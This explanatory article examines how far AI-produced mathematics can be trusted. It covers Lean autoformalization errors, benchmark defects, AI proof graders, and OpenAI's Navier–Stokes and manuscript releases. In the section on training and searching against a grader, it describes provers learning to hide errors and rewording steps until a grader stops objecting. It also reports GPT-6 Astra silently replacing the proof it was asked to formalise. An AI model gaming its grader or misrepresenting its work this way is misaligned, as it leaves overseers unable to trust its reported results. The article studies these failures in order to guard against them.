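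### How large the gap is

The researchers compared eight systems on the same 227 statements, taken from textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. The books contain no Lean code that could serve as an answer key, so the researchers used the two judges throughout. The gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share that the judges accepted ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The table shows four of these systems and two newer models, for which GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

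| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap, in points | Translation errors found in the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Goedel-Prover, one attempt | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with all three tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 11.0 | 0.4 |
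| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 12.8 | 1.3 |

A small gap can mean that few translations compiled. Someone with a translation that compiles needs to know what share of such translations are wrong. The judges rejected 67 of the agent's 198 compiling translations (34%) and 33 of the 47 from Goedel-Prover, a model trained to write proofs (70%).

These figures partly reflect the judges' own mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of human reviewers. Three reviewers examined all 67 rejected translations from the agent and, by majority vote, confirmed 54 as unfaithful, which gives the 23.8 points in the table. The reviewers also scored 59 outputs from Aristotle, and the automatic criterion matched their majority verdict on 54 of them. Of the 46 outputs the criterion accepted, the majority considered 44 faithful.

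That last result is weaker evidence about the false-acceptance rate than it seems, because most of Aristotle's translations were good. The majority of reviewers found only six of the compiled translations unfaithful, and the judges accepted two of those six. One of the two was borderline, and the reviewers disagreed about it. Six cases are too few to estimate the rate, but they give no reason to think it is low.

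The newer models raise the opposite problem. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only four. The review attributed the other 50 rejections to mistakes by the judge, defective textbook statements, or both. A judge looks worse as translators improve because a larger share of its rejections are mistaken, even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose a judge is wrong 10% of the time, and 10 translations in 1,000 are unfaithful. It rejects 9 of those 10, but also 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so only about 8% of the translations it rejects are unfaithful.

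The improvement is probably large, but the study doesn't show how many errors remain. No person reviewed the newer models' accepted translations, some of the translations Opus 5.5 reviewed were its own, and the models may have seen the public textbooks in training. The review missed about one error in six on cases that people had labelled. The study also contains no research-level mathematics, where a translator often has to define new concepts. An audit by Bourigault and colleagues was less favourable, finding only about 43% of proved statements faithful, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

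### Defects in published benchmarks

Developers measure AI provers on collections of formal statements, and these contain the same errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five well-known Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings, such as a division whose denominator the checker could not show to be nonzero. Lean certified 398 of them as real defects. Of those, 199 were axioms in a single benchmark, and 79 were statements with a counterexample. The versions overlap, so the totals do not give an error rate.

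Defects in a statement can raise or lower a prover's score. Two provers solved none of 20 statements with certified defects that made them unprovable. After researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores, and provers scored lower on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, after people repaired its weakened statements.

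Some errors are already in the English problem statement before it is translated into Lean. One problem in ProverBench asks for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy and sets u = y − 2x. Substituting gives u² − 3x² = 1, so the solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The problem swaps u and x, and a faithful translation would preserve the mistake. Mathlib's definitions also change over time, so a statement checked under one version may compile with a different meaning under another. A record that a statement is faithful should therefore include the Lean and Mathlib versions.

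### Ways to check a formal statement

The most direct method is for an expert to read the proved statement. They start with the theorem and read each definition it uses, and the definitions those use, until they reach ones they already trust. At each level they check the types of the variables, the order of "for every" and "there exists", the hypotheses, the conclusion, and special cases such as zero and the empty set. They can skip the lemmas inside the proof, because the kernel checks them and the lemmas do not affect what the theorem says.

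Chen and colleagues use this to limit how much people have to read on Prove2Me, a platform where AI agents contribute proofs. People examine the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestones, and agents may add any other lemmas. But expert reviewers miss errors. For the matrix example above, three reviewers gave the same Lean statement scores of 10, 5 and 2. Zhang and colleagues also used Lean to show that the majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, including one that omitted the condition a ≤ b, which the original theorem needed.

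Blind translation back into English helps people who cannot read Lean. On Prove2Me it works as follows.

1. An AI receives the Lean statement and its definitions, but not the original text.
2. It writes out in ordinary mathematics what the code literally states, including every hypothesis.
3. A person compares this version with the original.

For a statement connected with Erdős problem 390, the AI pointed out that the theorem allowed n = 0 and did not require the two sets it mentioned to be related, though a reader could easily have assumed otherwise. Theo, the system described in *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026), first removes all comments from the code, since a comment may reveal what the translator intended. It also compares the code directly with the original and uses different models for the checks.

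Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation back can itself be wrong. A model that recognises a famous theorem may write down the textbook version and fail to notice that the code omits a condition. If it reports "prime number" without looking up the definition in the code, the reader does not learn how the code defines the term. Using several AIs does not remove the risk, since they may all misread the statement in the same way.

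Another approach is to test whether known facts follow from a definition. Suppose someone defines a prime as a natural number whose only divisors are 1 and itself. The test "1 is not prime" fails and exposes the error. For every new concept, Theo lists well-known properties, translates them and tries to prove them. A failure may mean that the definition is wrong, or only that it makes proofs awkward. Success shows only that the definition has the properties on the list.

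In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) extend such tests to whole theorems and run them in both directions. They check whether a translation has the consequences the original should have, which catches translations that are too weak, and whether it follows from facts that ought to imply the original, which catches those that are too strong. On 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, they report catching 89.6% of unfaithful translations while wrongly flagging 3.0% of faithful ones. Language models acting as judges caught 63.3%. The tests and the benchmark's labels are based on the same four common kinds of error, so the method may do less well on other errors. Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that it cannot detect a difference in convention that leaves every test result unchanged.

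Searching for counterexamples takes little computation and works best before anyone attempts a proof. A program that tries small natural numbers, where 0 − 1 is defined as 0, quickly finds that (a − b) + b = a fails at a = 0 and b = 1. Once a statement is proved it has no counterexamples, but its hypotheses may still be impossible to satisfy together, which would make the theorem empty. To test for this, the checker looks for one example that satisfies them all, or tries to derive a contradiction from them. Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one hypothesis or constant at a time and repeating the check. If the result survives a change that should have mattered, the proof never used that item. None of these checks would reveal that x + 1/x ≥ 2 is missing its clause about equality, because the remaining statement is true and applies to every positive number.

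Language models can look for such omissions, though they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It is therefore useful for choosing what an expert should read first.

If a trusted formal version of the statement exists, a program can search for a Lean proof that it is equivalent to the version being checked. An equivalence proof allows the wording to differ, whereas Comparator, which volunteers used for the Riemann proof, requires an exact match. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations, each including one that an expert had confirmed. Their program proved 113 pairs equivalent, including 67 with different wording. The other 70 remained undecided, because failing to find a proof in a limited search does not show that the statements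 differ.

When two statements are already theorems, proving them equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing. In logic any two true statements imply each other, so Lean can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem once it has a proof of each. Zhang and colleagues therefore required each proof to use the statement it started from. Comparing definitions avoids much of this problem. A proof that two definitions of "prime" agree on every natural number shows that they define the same set of numbers, though someone must still have read the trusted definition.

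### What OpenAI proved about the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for settling whether their solutions stay smooth. The official problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the question. Statements A and B say that smooth solutions always exist, A for a fluid filling all of space and B for one that repeats periodically. *The Navier Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2023) explains that both assume no external force. Statements C and D say that smooth solutions can break down in the same two settings, and they allow a smooth external force.

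On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a written proof and a Lean formalisation showing that a fluid initially at rest, acted on by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time while its energy stays finite. A singularity is a point where the solution stops being smooth. OpenAI's description of the Lean code identifies its two theorems as alternatives C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. They do not establish whether a fluid can break down with no external force, so A and B remain open, and headlines about "solving Navier–Stokes" can easily give the wrong impression.

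The force appears as f in the main equation, where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Anyone can choose a flow and then define the force f as whatever makes the two sides of the equation equal. For example, take a smooth, incompressible velocity field φ(x) and let u = φ(x)/(1 − t). The velocity becomes infinite at t = 1, and in general so does the force. If a formal statement required f to be smooth only before t = 1, breakdown would be almost trivial to prove. Alternative C requires f to be smooth at all times, including the moment of breakdown, so the difficulty is finding a flow in which the terms that become infinite cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. A reader of the Lean statement should therefore look closely at the conditions on f.

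Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives a separate Lean version of the official alternatives. It deals explicitly with details such as the derivative at time zero, where only later times are available. If a Lean proof showed that OpenAI's theorem implies DeepMind's version of C, readers would not have to trust OpenAI's wording, though they would still have to check DeepMind's. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), posted the day after the announcement, one reader thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, and presumed that someone had already checked the statement.

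The most detailed published criticism concerns the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they found that it does not follow the proof in OpenAI's paper. In one place, the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. The Lean result is weaker, though evidently strong enough for the final theorem. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument. They used GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches and checked these examples by hand. They conclude that the Lean proof does not establish that the paper's proof is correct, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

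One of their small experiments shows how this happens. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1, with a proof based on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result even though the original proof was wrong.

Someone who needs only the Navier–Stokes theorem can therefore rely on the Lean proof once they are satisfied with the statement it proves, but reusing an estimate from the paper depends on the paper itself being right and requires checking that estimate separately. OpenAI maintains that the result resolves the official problem, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company does not intend to claim the prize.

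### The same errors in software specifications

When engineers prove a program correct, they prove that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must do. The specification can be wrong in the same ways as a theorem. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in it requires the output to contain the same items as the input.

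An impossible precondition has the same effect as an impossible hypothesis. If a specification requires correct behaviour only for inputs that are both empty and nonempty, every program satisfies it. A specification's conventions may also differ from the computer's. For example, the specification may treat whole numbers as unlimited, while the computer stores them in a fixed number of bits, so that adding two large positive numbers can give a negative result. A proof based on unlimited numbers would not cover that case.

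Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite studies of industrial verification in which specification faults made up a substantial share of the problems that proof attempts uncovered. They also note that the team behind seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, had to revise its specification many times to match the behaviour it wanted. Trying to prove a program correct thus helps to find errors in the specification, mainly those that make it impossible to satisfy. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so engineers have to look for that fault deliberately, for example by writing plainly wrong programs and confirming that they fail to meet the specification.

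The remedies from mathematics also apply to software, but a mathematician can usually compare a formal theorem with a published statement. A software engineer may have only a few pages of requirements and the expectations of the program's intended users. Engineers can ask those users what should happen in particular cases and check the specification against their answers, but they may not think to ask about the case that later causes a failure.

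## Judging proofs written in ordinary language

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and AI systems often do the same. An informal proof is either correct or not, but a proof assistant's kernel cannot check it as it stands. A person or another AI has to read it and judge whether it is correct, and both make mistakes.

Here is a short informal proof that √8 is irrational, meaning that it is not a fraction of two whole numbers.

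*Suppose √8 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 8b², so 8 divides a², and therefore 8 divides a. Write a = 8c. Then 64c² = 8b², so b² = 8c², and 8 divides b as well. This contradicts the assumption that a/b was in lowest terms.*

The textbook proof that √2 is irrational becomes wrong if 2 is replaced with 8, even though √8 is also irrational. The altered proof assumes that if 8 divides a², then 8 divides a. This fails for a = 4, because 8 divides 16 but not 4. The rule does hold for prime numbers such as 2. The philosophers Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, report that early language models reliably proved that √2 is irrational but often failed for √3, √8 or √23.

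This proof is easy to repair. Since √8 = 2√2, if √8 were a fraction then √2 would be one too. Tanswell and Berg call a proof "fixable" when experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. A grader who finds an error therefore also has to judge whether the proof is fixable.

### How referees read a proof

Journals ask other mathematicians, called referees, to assess submitted papers. Some studies that Tanswell and Berg review suggest that mathematicians often "zoom out" when they read a proof, checking the main idea and whether the tools suit the problem, but eye-tracking experiments suggest that they read line by line. Studies of peer review indicate that referees often do not check correctness thoroughly, or at all.

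Experienced referees know where human authors tend to go wrong, so they skim the routine parts of a proof, where competent mathematicians rarely make mistakes. But a language model can make a mistake anywhere. In the proof about √8, the error is in the most familiar line, which a specialist has seen hundreds of times with a 2 in place of the 8.

Refereeing does catch serious errors. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a reviewer then found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to fix, as Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts. Referees can also fail to reach a verdict. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees could not certify it as a whole. Hales turned to a proof assistant instead, and formalising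 the proof took about 20 years of human work, according to The Indian Express.

### How an AI grader reads one

The simplest AI grader is a language model asked to find any mistakes in a proof. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one in *FaithSieve* on 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university problems from six advanced fields. For each proof, the grader had to answer "correct" or give the number of the first wrong step. Experts had verified the right answers. The researchers compared GPT-5.4 reading the proofs directly with their own system, FaithSieve, which uses the same model but also collects evidence from Lean.

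| Grader | Exactly right, olympiad | Exactly right, university |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reading directly | 253 of 350 (72.3%) | 150 of 200 (75.0%) |
| FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | 285 of 350 (81.4%) | 169 of 200 (84.5%) |

FaithSieve checks a proof as follows.

1. The model splits each written step into single inferences and records what the proof has assumed, and what it still has to show, before and after each one.
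2. It rates how suspicious each inference is, from 0 to 1. It picks the earliest one rated above 0.6, together with a few that come before it.
3. It writes out what each chosen inference requires, for example "if 8 divides a², then 8 divides a".
4. It translates this into Lean, scores how faithful the translation is, revises it if necessary and looks for a proof or a refutation. Plain numerical equations go to an algebra program.
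5. It combines the results and names the first wrong step, or accepts the proof.

Giving Lean the whole theorem would not check the written proof, because a good prover would find its own proof that √8 is irrational. Checking a single step can also mislead. The step concluding that 8 divides a comes after the assumption that a² = 8b², which no positive whole numbers satisfy. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean could correctly certify the bad step. The error shows up only if the grader tests the general rule behind the step.

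None of the percentages in the table is a false-acceptance rate. GPT-5.4's 97 failures on the olympiad set may include wrong proofs that it accepted, correct proofs that it rejected, and wrong proofs that it rejected while blaming the wrong step. Only the first kind counts towards the false-acceptance rate. Overall accuracy at telling correct proofs from wrong ones would not give that rate either. A grader that is right about 90% of a set with 100 correct and 100 wrong proofs might accept 20 of the wrong ones or none. Anyone choosing a grader should therefore ask for its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates separately.

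Research-level proofs are harder to grade, because no one has an answer to compare them with. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether the proofs are correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts judged one attempt wrong even though OpenAI had been confident in it, and that after the experts' comments the company thought at least five attempts were likely correct. Ten problems are too few to estimate an error rate.

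### The chance that an accepted proof is correct

A grader's error rates do not by themselves tell a reader how far to trust a proof that it has accepted. That also depends on how many of the proofs it receives are correct. Let p be the share of submitted proofs that are correct, s the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts, and f its false-acceptance rate. Out of N proofs, pN are correct and the grader accepts psN of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong and it accepts (1 − p)fN of those. The chance that an accepted proof is correct is therefore

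ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to a million proofs in three invented cases.

| p | s | f | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Chance an accepted proof is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 570,000 | 40,000 | 93% |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 10⁻⁹ | 950 | 0.001 | over 99.999% |

The grader in the middle row accepts wrong proofs at half the rate of the one in the top row, but its approval is still nearly worthless because wrong proofs outnumber correct ones by 999 to 1. Acceptance by a fallible grader is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where most attempts fail and where people most want to know whether one has succeeded. The value p = 0.001 might suit a weak prover working on a famous open problem, but it is not an estimate for any current system, and p rises as provers improve.

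For an accepted proof to be 90% likely to be correct when p is 0.001, f would have to be about 1 in 9,500. A test set of a few hundred proofs is too small to establish that. Even a grader that rejected all 300 wrong proofs in a test might have an f as high as 1%, and then only about 9% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

The bottom row represents formal checking. Nobody has measured its 10⁻⁹ error rate by testing; it is an assumed figure for a kernel that people have other reasons to think sound. It also leaves out errors in translating proofs into Lean. Suppose that for one wrong proof in 1,000, an AI produces a valid Lean proof of a different statement and nobody notices. Then f is 0.001, and the chance that an accepted result is correct drops from over 99.999% to 49%.

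### Why a second grader may add little

If two graders each accept 5% of wrong proofs and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.25% of wrong proofs. In the middle row of the table, requiring both to accept would raise the chance that an accepted proof is correct from 2% to about 27%.

But two language models trained on much the same text are likely to miss the same errors. Suppose 4% of wrong proofs contain an error that neither model can detect, and each model independently accepts about 1% of the rest. Each model still has an f of about 5%. Together they accept 4.01% of wrong proofs, so the second model catches only about a fifth of the wrong proofs that the first accepted. Adding a hundred more models with the same blind spot could not bring f below 4%. The chance that an accepted proof is correct stays at about 2%.

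Repetition works when the repeated tests are independent. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers picks a random number and uses it in a check that every prime passes. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices. Fifteen rounds with fresh random choices therefore let a composite through less than once in a billion times. Asking the same model fifteen times whether a proof is correct offers no such guarantee, because the model may overlook the same error each time.

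A second check is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. A counterexample search would show that the bad step in the √8 proof fails at a = 4, however natural the sentence sounds. To find out how much a second grader adds, the user can run both graders on proofs known to be wrong and count how many they both accept. Multiplying their separate acceptance rates can't replace this count, because it assumes that their errors are independent.

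### Training and searching against a grader

A grader's false-acceptance rate is an average over the wrong proofs it is given, so the rate can change when the prover changes. Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong proofs whose error is easy to see and 60% of those that hide the error behind a phrase such as "by a standard argument". If 5% of a prover's wrong proofs hide the error, the grader's false-acceptance rate is about 5%.

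Suppose a developer trains the prover by rewarding every proof the grader accepts. A wrong proof with a hidden error earns a reward 30 times as often as one with a plain error, so training makes hidden errors more common. Once they make up half of all wrong proofs, f is 31%, even though the grader hasn't changed. The developer might see acceptance rates climb and conclude that the prover was getting better at mathematics.

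This can happen without the prover intending to deceive. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and Fields Medal winner, told Live Science that AI systems given a goal will "cheat like crazy" to achieve it. Training against a grader gives them the goal of getting their proofs accepted, which is close to the goal of writing correct proofs only while the grader is hard to fool.

Searching has a similar effect without any training. With f at 5%, fifty independent wrong attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one acceptance. If a company shows only the accepted attempt, the relevant f is the chance that a problem its system cannot solve still yields an accepted proof. Feedback can raise that chance further. When the grader objects that a step lacks justification, the prover can either justify the step or reword it until the objection goes away. AI translators face the same choice when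 Lean reports an error.

A developer can protect against this by keeping one grader out of training and search, and by having experts remeasure its error rates on the trained prover's proofs. Readers of a published proof also need to know how many attempts there were and who or what chose between them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems in algebra, geometry, computer science and other subjects. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify hypotheses and update a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar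 tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Lean versions exist for 300 of the 719 main results that remain. For the other 419, readers have to rely on the written argument. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the release. That figure counts only what people noticed in the first days, and reading research mathematics takes much longer, so it is not an error rate. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. He expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

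Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), dated 29 November, still reports three withdrawals. It also says that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His view is an informed forecast, not the outcome of a review.

Readers could better judge the rest if they knew how many problems OpenAI tried. The blog post *Slopocalypse*, which is sharply critical of the release, says that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. Suppose, for illustration, that the company released every result accepted by a grader with s = 0.95, and that this produced the 372 results. If the grader's f was 5%, about 190 of them would be wrong, and if it was 1%, about 36 would be. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve,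 which would help readers make this kind of estimate.

Errors also spread from one manuscript to another. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that this did not surprise him, and that OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. If a manuscript relies on four unchecked results, and its own argument and those four are each independently 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all five are correct is only 77%. Before using one of these results, a reader should therefore find out which others it depends on.

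Poor writing slows the reading further. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the ones he looked at cited other authors better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. The model labelled at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". That verdict is hard to use without knowing how often the model gives the same label to correct proofs.

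### What a proof is for

The acceptance formula treats a proof as a way to find out whether a statement is true. Some mathematicians and philosophers think a proof has to do more than that, and they disagree about whether a machine's proof can.

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a written proof does not by itself make a theorem trustworthy. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem as they read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. The three computer scientists thought that formal proofs about computer programs would never gain trust this way, because such proofs were too long and dull for anyone to read.

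The best reply is that a kernel can now check the proof, so people need only agree on the kernel, the definitions and the statement. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A committee of five physicists accepted the claim on 10 November after checking that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Buzzard adds that some 20-author papers by human mathematicians are already beyond any single person's understanding.

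This reply addresses the worry about truth better than the worry about understanding. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that a result contributes through the intuition it offers, the techniques it uses and the perspectives it opens for others. A million-line proof that nobody can follow provides little of this. Tao made a related point in a lecture on 9 October. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide exploration but are not the destination, and argued that failed attempts can teach mathematicians more than the final solution.

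Tao has also warned about arguments that persuade without being correct. Bad mathematicians used to write badly too, stressing the wrong things, so a referee could learn something from the style. He thinks AI has "broken that signal" because its answers look convincing whether they are right or wrong. The best answer is Tao's own proposal to make AI systems write in a formally verified language, which would in principle solve most of the problem. The October release suggests that bad writing is no longer evidence of bad mathematics either, since a manuscript can be nearly unreadable and still have a valid Lean proof.

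Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask whether a computer's answer can give a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning alone and not on observation or experiment. The Four Colour Theorem says that four colours are enough for any map, and its first proof, in the 1970s, used a computer to check 1,834 cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that believing the result meant trusting a piece of equipment, as in an experiment. Duede and Davey side with the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma may use it without first testing whether her memory is reliable, but must stop if she finds a reason to doubt it. The computer likewise carried out reasoning that its users understood and could have followed case by case.

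Nobody can follow a language model's workings in that way. Duede and Davey liken the model to a genius whose explanations make no sense to anyone. A long record of being right would be a good reason to believe the genius, but an empirical one, like the reason people have for trusting a thermometer. They argue that if the model instead writes a formal proof and a program checks each step as a person would, users can gain a priori knowledge of the theorem through the checker, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

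Tanswell and Berg argue that adding a checker doesn't solve the problem. A second language model often has to translate the informal proof into a formal one, and the result may be trivial or circular, or rely on an extra assumption. The check is then only as reliable as the translation. This objection matters to anyone who wants to know whether the informal proof is correct, as the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code showed. It matters much less to someone who only wants the theorem, because they can read the formal statement and list the axioms without trusting the model.

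Tanswell and Berg mainly argue that a language model's output can never give proper mathematical justification, no matter how reliable the model becomes. A model learns from a finite number of examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. It might have learned a version of addition that agrees with the usual one except on line 1,389 of a proof, where 2 + 2 makes 5, and no record of past success could rule this out. People also learn from finitely many examples, but Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture and have long experience of agreeing with one another, whereas language models are already known to respond in strange and arbitrary ways.

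That answer makes the argument depend on how models behave, and much of the cited evidence comes from GPT-4 and earlier systems. If later models stop behaving arbitrarily, there will be less reason to treat them differently from people. The argument also concerns taking a model's word for something, which nobody has to do with line 1,389. A kernel that uses ordinary addition would reject that line, and so would a person who checked it.

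Tanswell and Berg doubt that people can reliably check long, complicated proofs written by AI. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for a setup in which the machine does the creative work and a person watches for its mistakes. People are poor at staying alert for rare events, so checking gets harder as the model improves and errors become rarer. Fluent writing also makes the remaining errors harder to see. Tanswell and Berg admit that their claim about how badly people detect errors is too general to test directly. They also accept that a proof someone can check in the traditional way is justified in the traditional way, whoever wrote it. Tools that direct readers to the most suspicious steps may reduce their doubt about longer proofs.

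Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a proof. Tanswell and Berg compare a highly reliable language model to the Miller–Rabin test, which mathematicians do not accept as a proof that a number is prime even when the chance of error is less than one in a billion. Yet software that generates encryption keys routinely relies on numbers that have passed only this kind of test. The software's designers know how small the chance of error is and can reduce it by running more rounds. Someone relying on an AI grader usually doesn't know its false-acceptance rate or how to reduce it.

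## Proving properties of an AI controller

A controller is a program that reads sensors and issues commands to a physical system, which engineers call the plant. Some controllers follow a short formula, and others are neural networks trained on data. For either kind, an engineer can sometimes prove that the plant will settle or never leave a safe range. The proof applies to a model of the plant, and nobody can prove that the model's equations match the plant itself.

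### Four ideas and one small controller

Suppose a platform should stay level, and x(k) is its tilt in degrees at step k. An engineer models it as

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

where u(k) is the controller's command. Without commands, any tilt grows by 20% a step. The controller reads the tilt and sets u(k) = −0.5x(k), which gives

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.5x(k) = 0.7x(k)

so each step leaves 70% of the previous tilt.

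A system is stable if it stays close to its target whenever it starts close enough. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if |x(0)| < δ, then |x(k)| < ε at every step k. The platform meets this condition with δ = ε because its tilt never grows. It is also asymptotically stable, meaning that x(k) tends to zero.

For most systems nobody can write down x(k) for every step, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which behaves like stored energy that keeps draining away. Exactly, V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V gets smaller at each step unless x is already zero. (To cover every starting point, V must also grow without limit as x does, and both V and the plant model must be continuous.) For the platform, V(x) = x² works:

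V(x(k+1)) = (0.7x(k))² = 0.49V(x(k))

A Lyapunov function is a certificate, like the factors of a composite number. Checking it means verifying a single inequality, which covers infinitely many starting points.

A stable system can still swing dangerously on the way to its target. To rule this out, engineers use a barrier certificate, a function B with B(x) ≤ 0 at every allowed starting state, B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and B(x(k+1)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x(k)) ≤ 0. A system that starts in an allowed state therefore never reaches an unsafe one. Suppose the platform starts within 1 degree of level and tilts beyond 2 degrees are unsafe. Then B(x) = x² − 1 works, because a tilt of at most 1 degree becomes a tilt of at most 0.7 degrees at the next step. It would still work if gusts of wind changed the tilt by as much as 0.3 degrees per step in either direction, since 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

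The reachable set R(k) contains the states the system can be in after k steps. R(0) is the set of starting states, and R(k+1) is the set of states that one step can produce from a state in R(k). If the platform starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.7 and 0.7 after one step and between −0.49 and 0.49 after two. The system is safe if no reachable set contains an unsafe state. When the exact set is too complicated to compute, a tool can compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set has no unsafe states, neither does the exact one.

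A kernel can check proofs of a controller's properties. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* includes a Lean proof that a system of the form x(k+1) = a·x(k) never leaves the interval from −r to r if it starts there and |a| ≤ 1. The paper also lists earlier machine-checked proofs in control theory, including one about a controller that swings a pendulum upright.

### When the device differs from the model

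Suppose the real platform's coefficient is 1.6 instead of the model's 1.2, perhaps because someone mounted a heavier load. The same controller now gives x(k+1) = 1.6x(k) − 0.5x(k) = 1.1x(k), and V grows by a factor of 1.21 a step. A tilt of 0.1 degrees passes 1 degree after 25 steps, whereas the model predicts about 0.00001 degrees. The device is unstable, but the proof contains no mistake and Lean would still accept it, because 1.2 is part of the statement and the kernel cannot check that value against the platform.

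Engineers can guard against this by proving the property for a range of plants. If the number is between 1.0 and 1.4, each step multiplies the tilt by between 0.5 and 0.9, so V falls to at most 0.81 of its previous value, and the same V works for every plant in the range. This controller works for any number between −0.5 and 1.5. An engineer who allowed for 1.6 would have failed to find a proof and might have chosen a stronger controller, such as u = −0.9x, which multiplies the tilt by 0.7 at each step when the number is 1.6.

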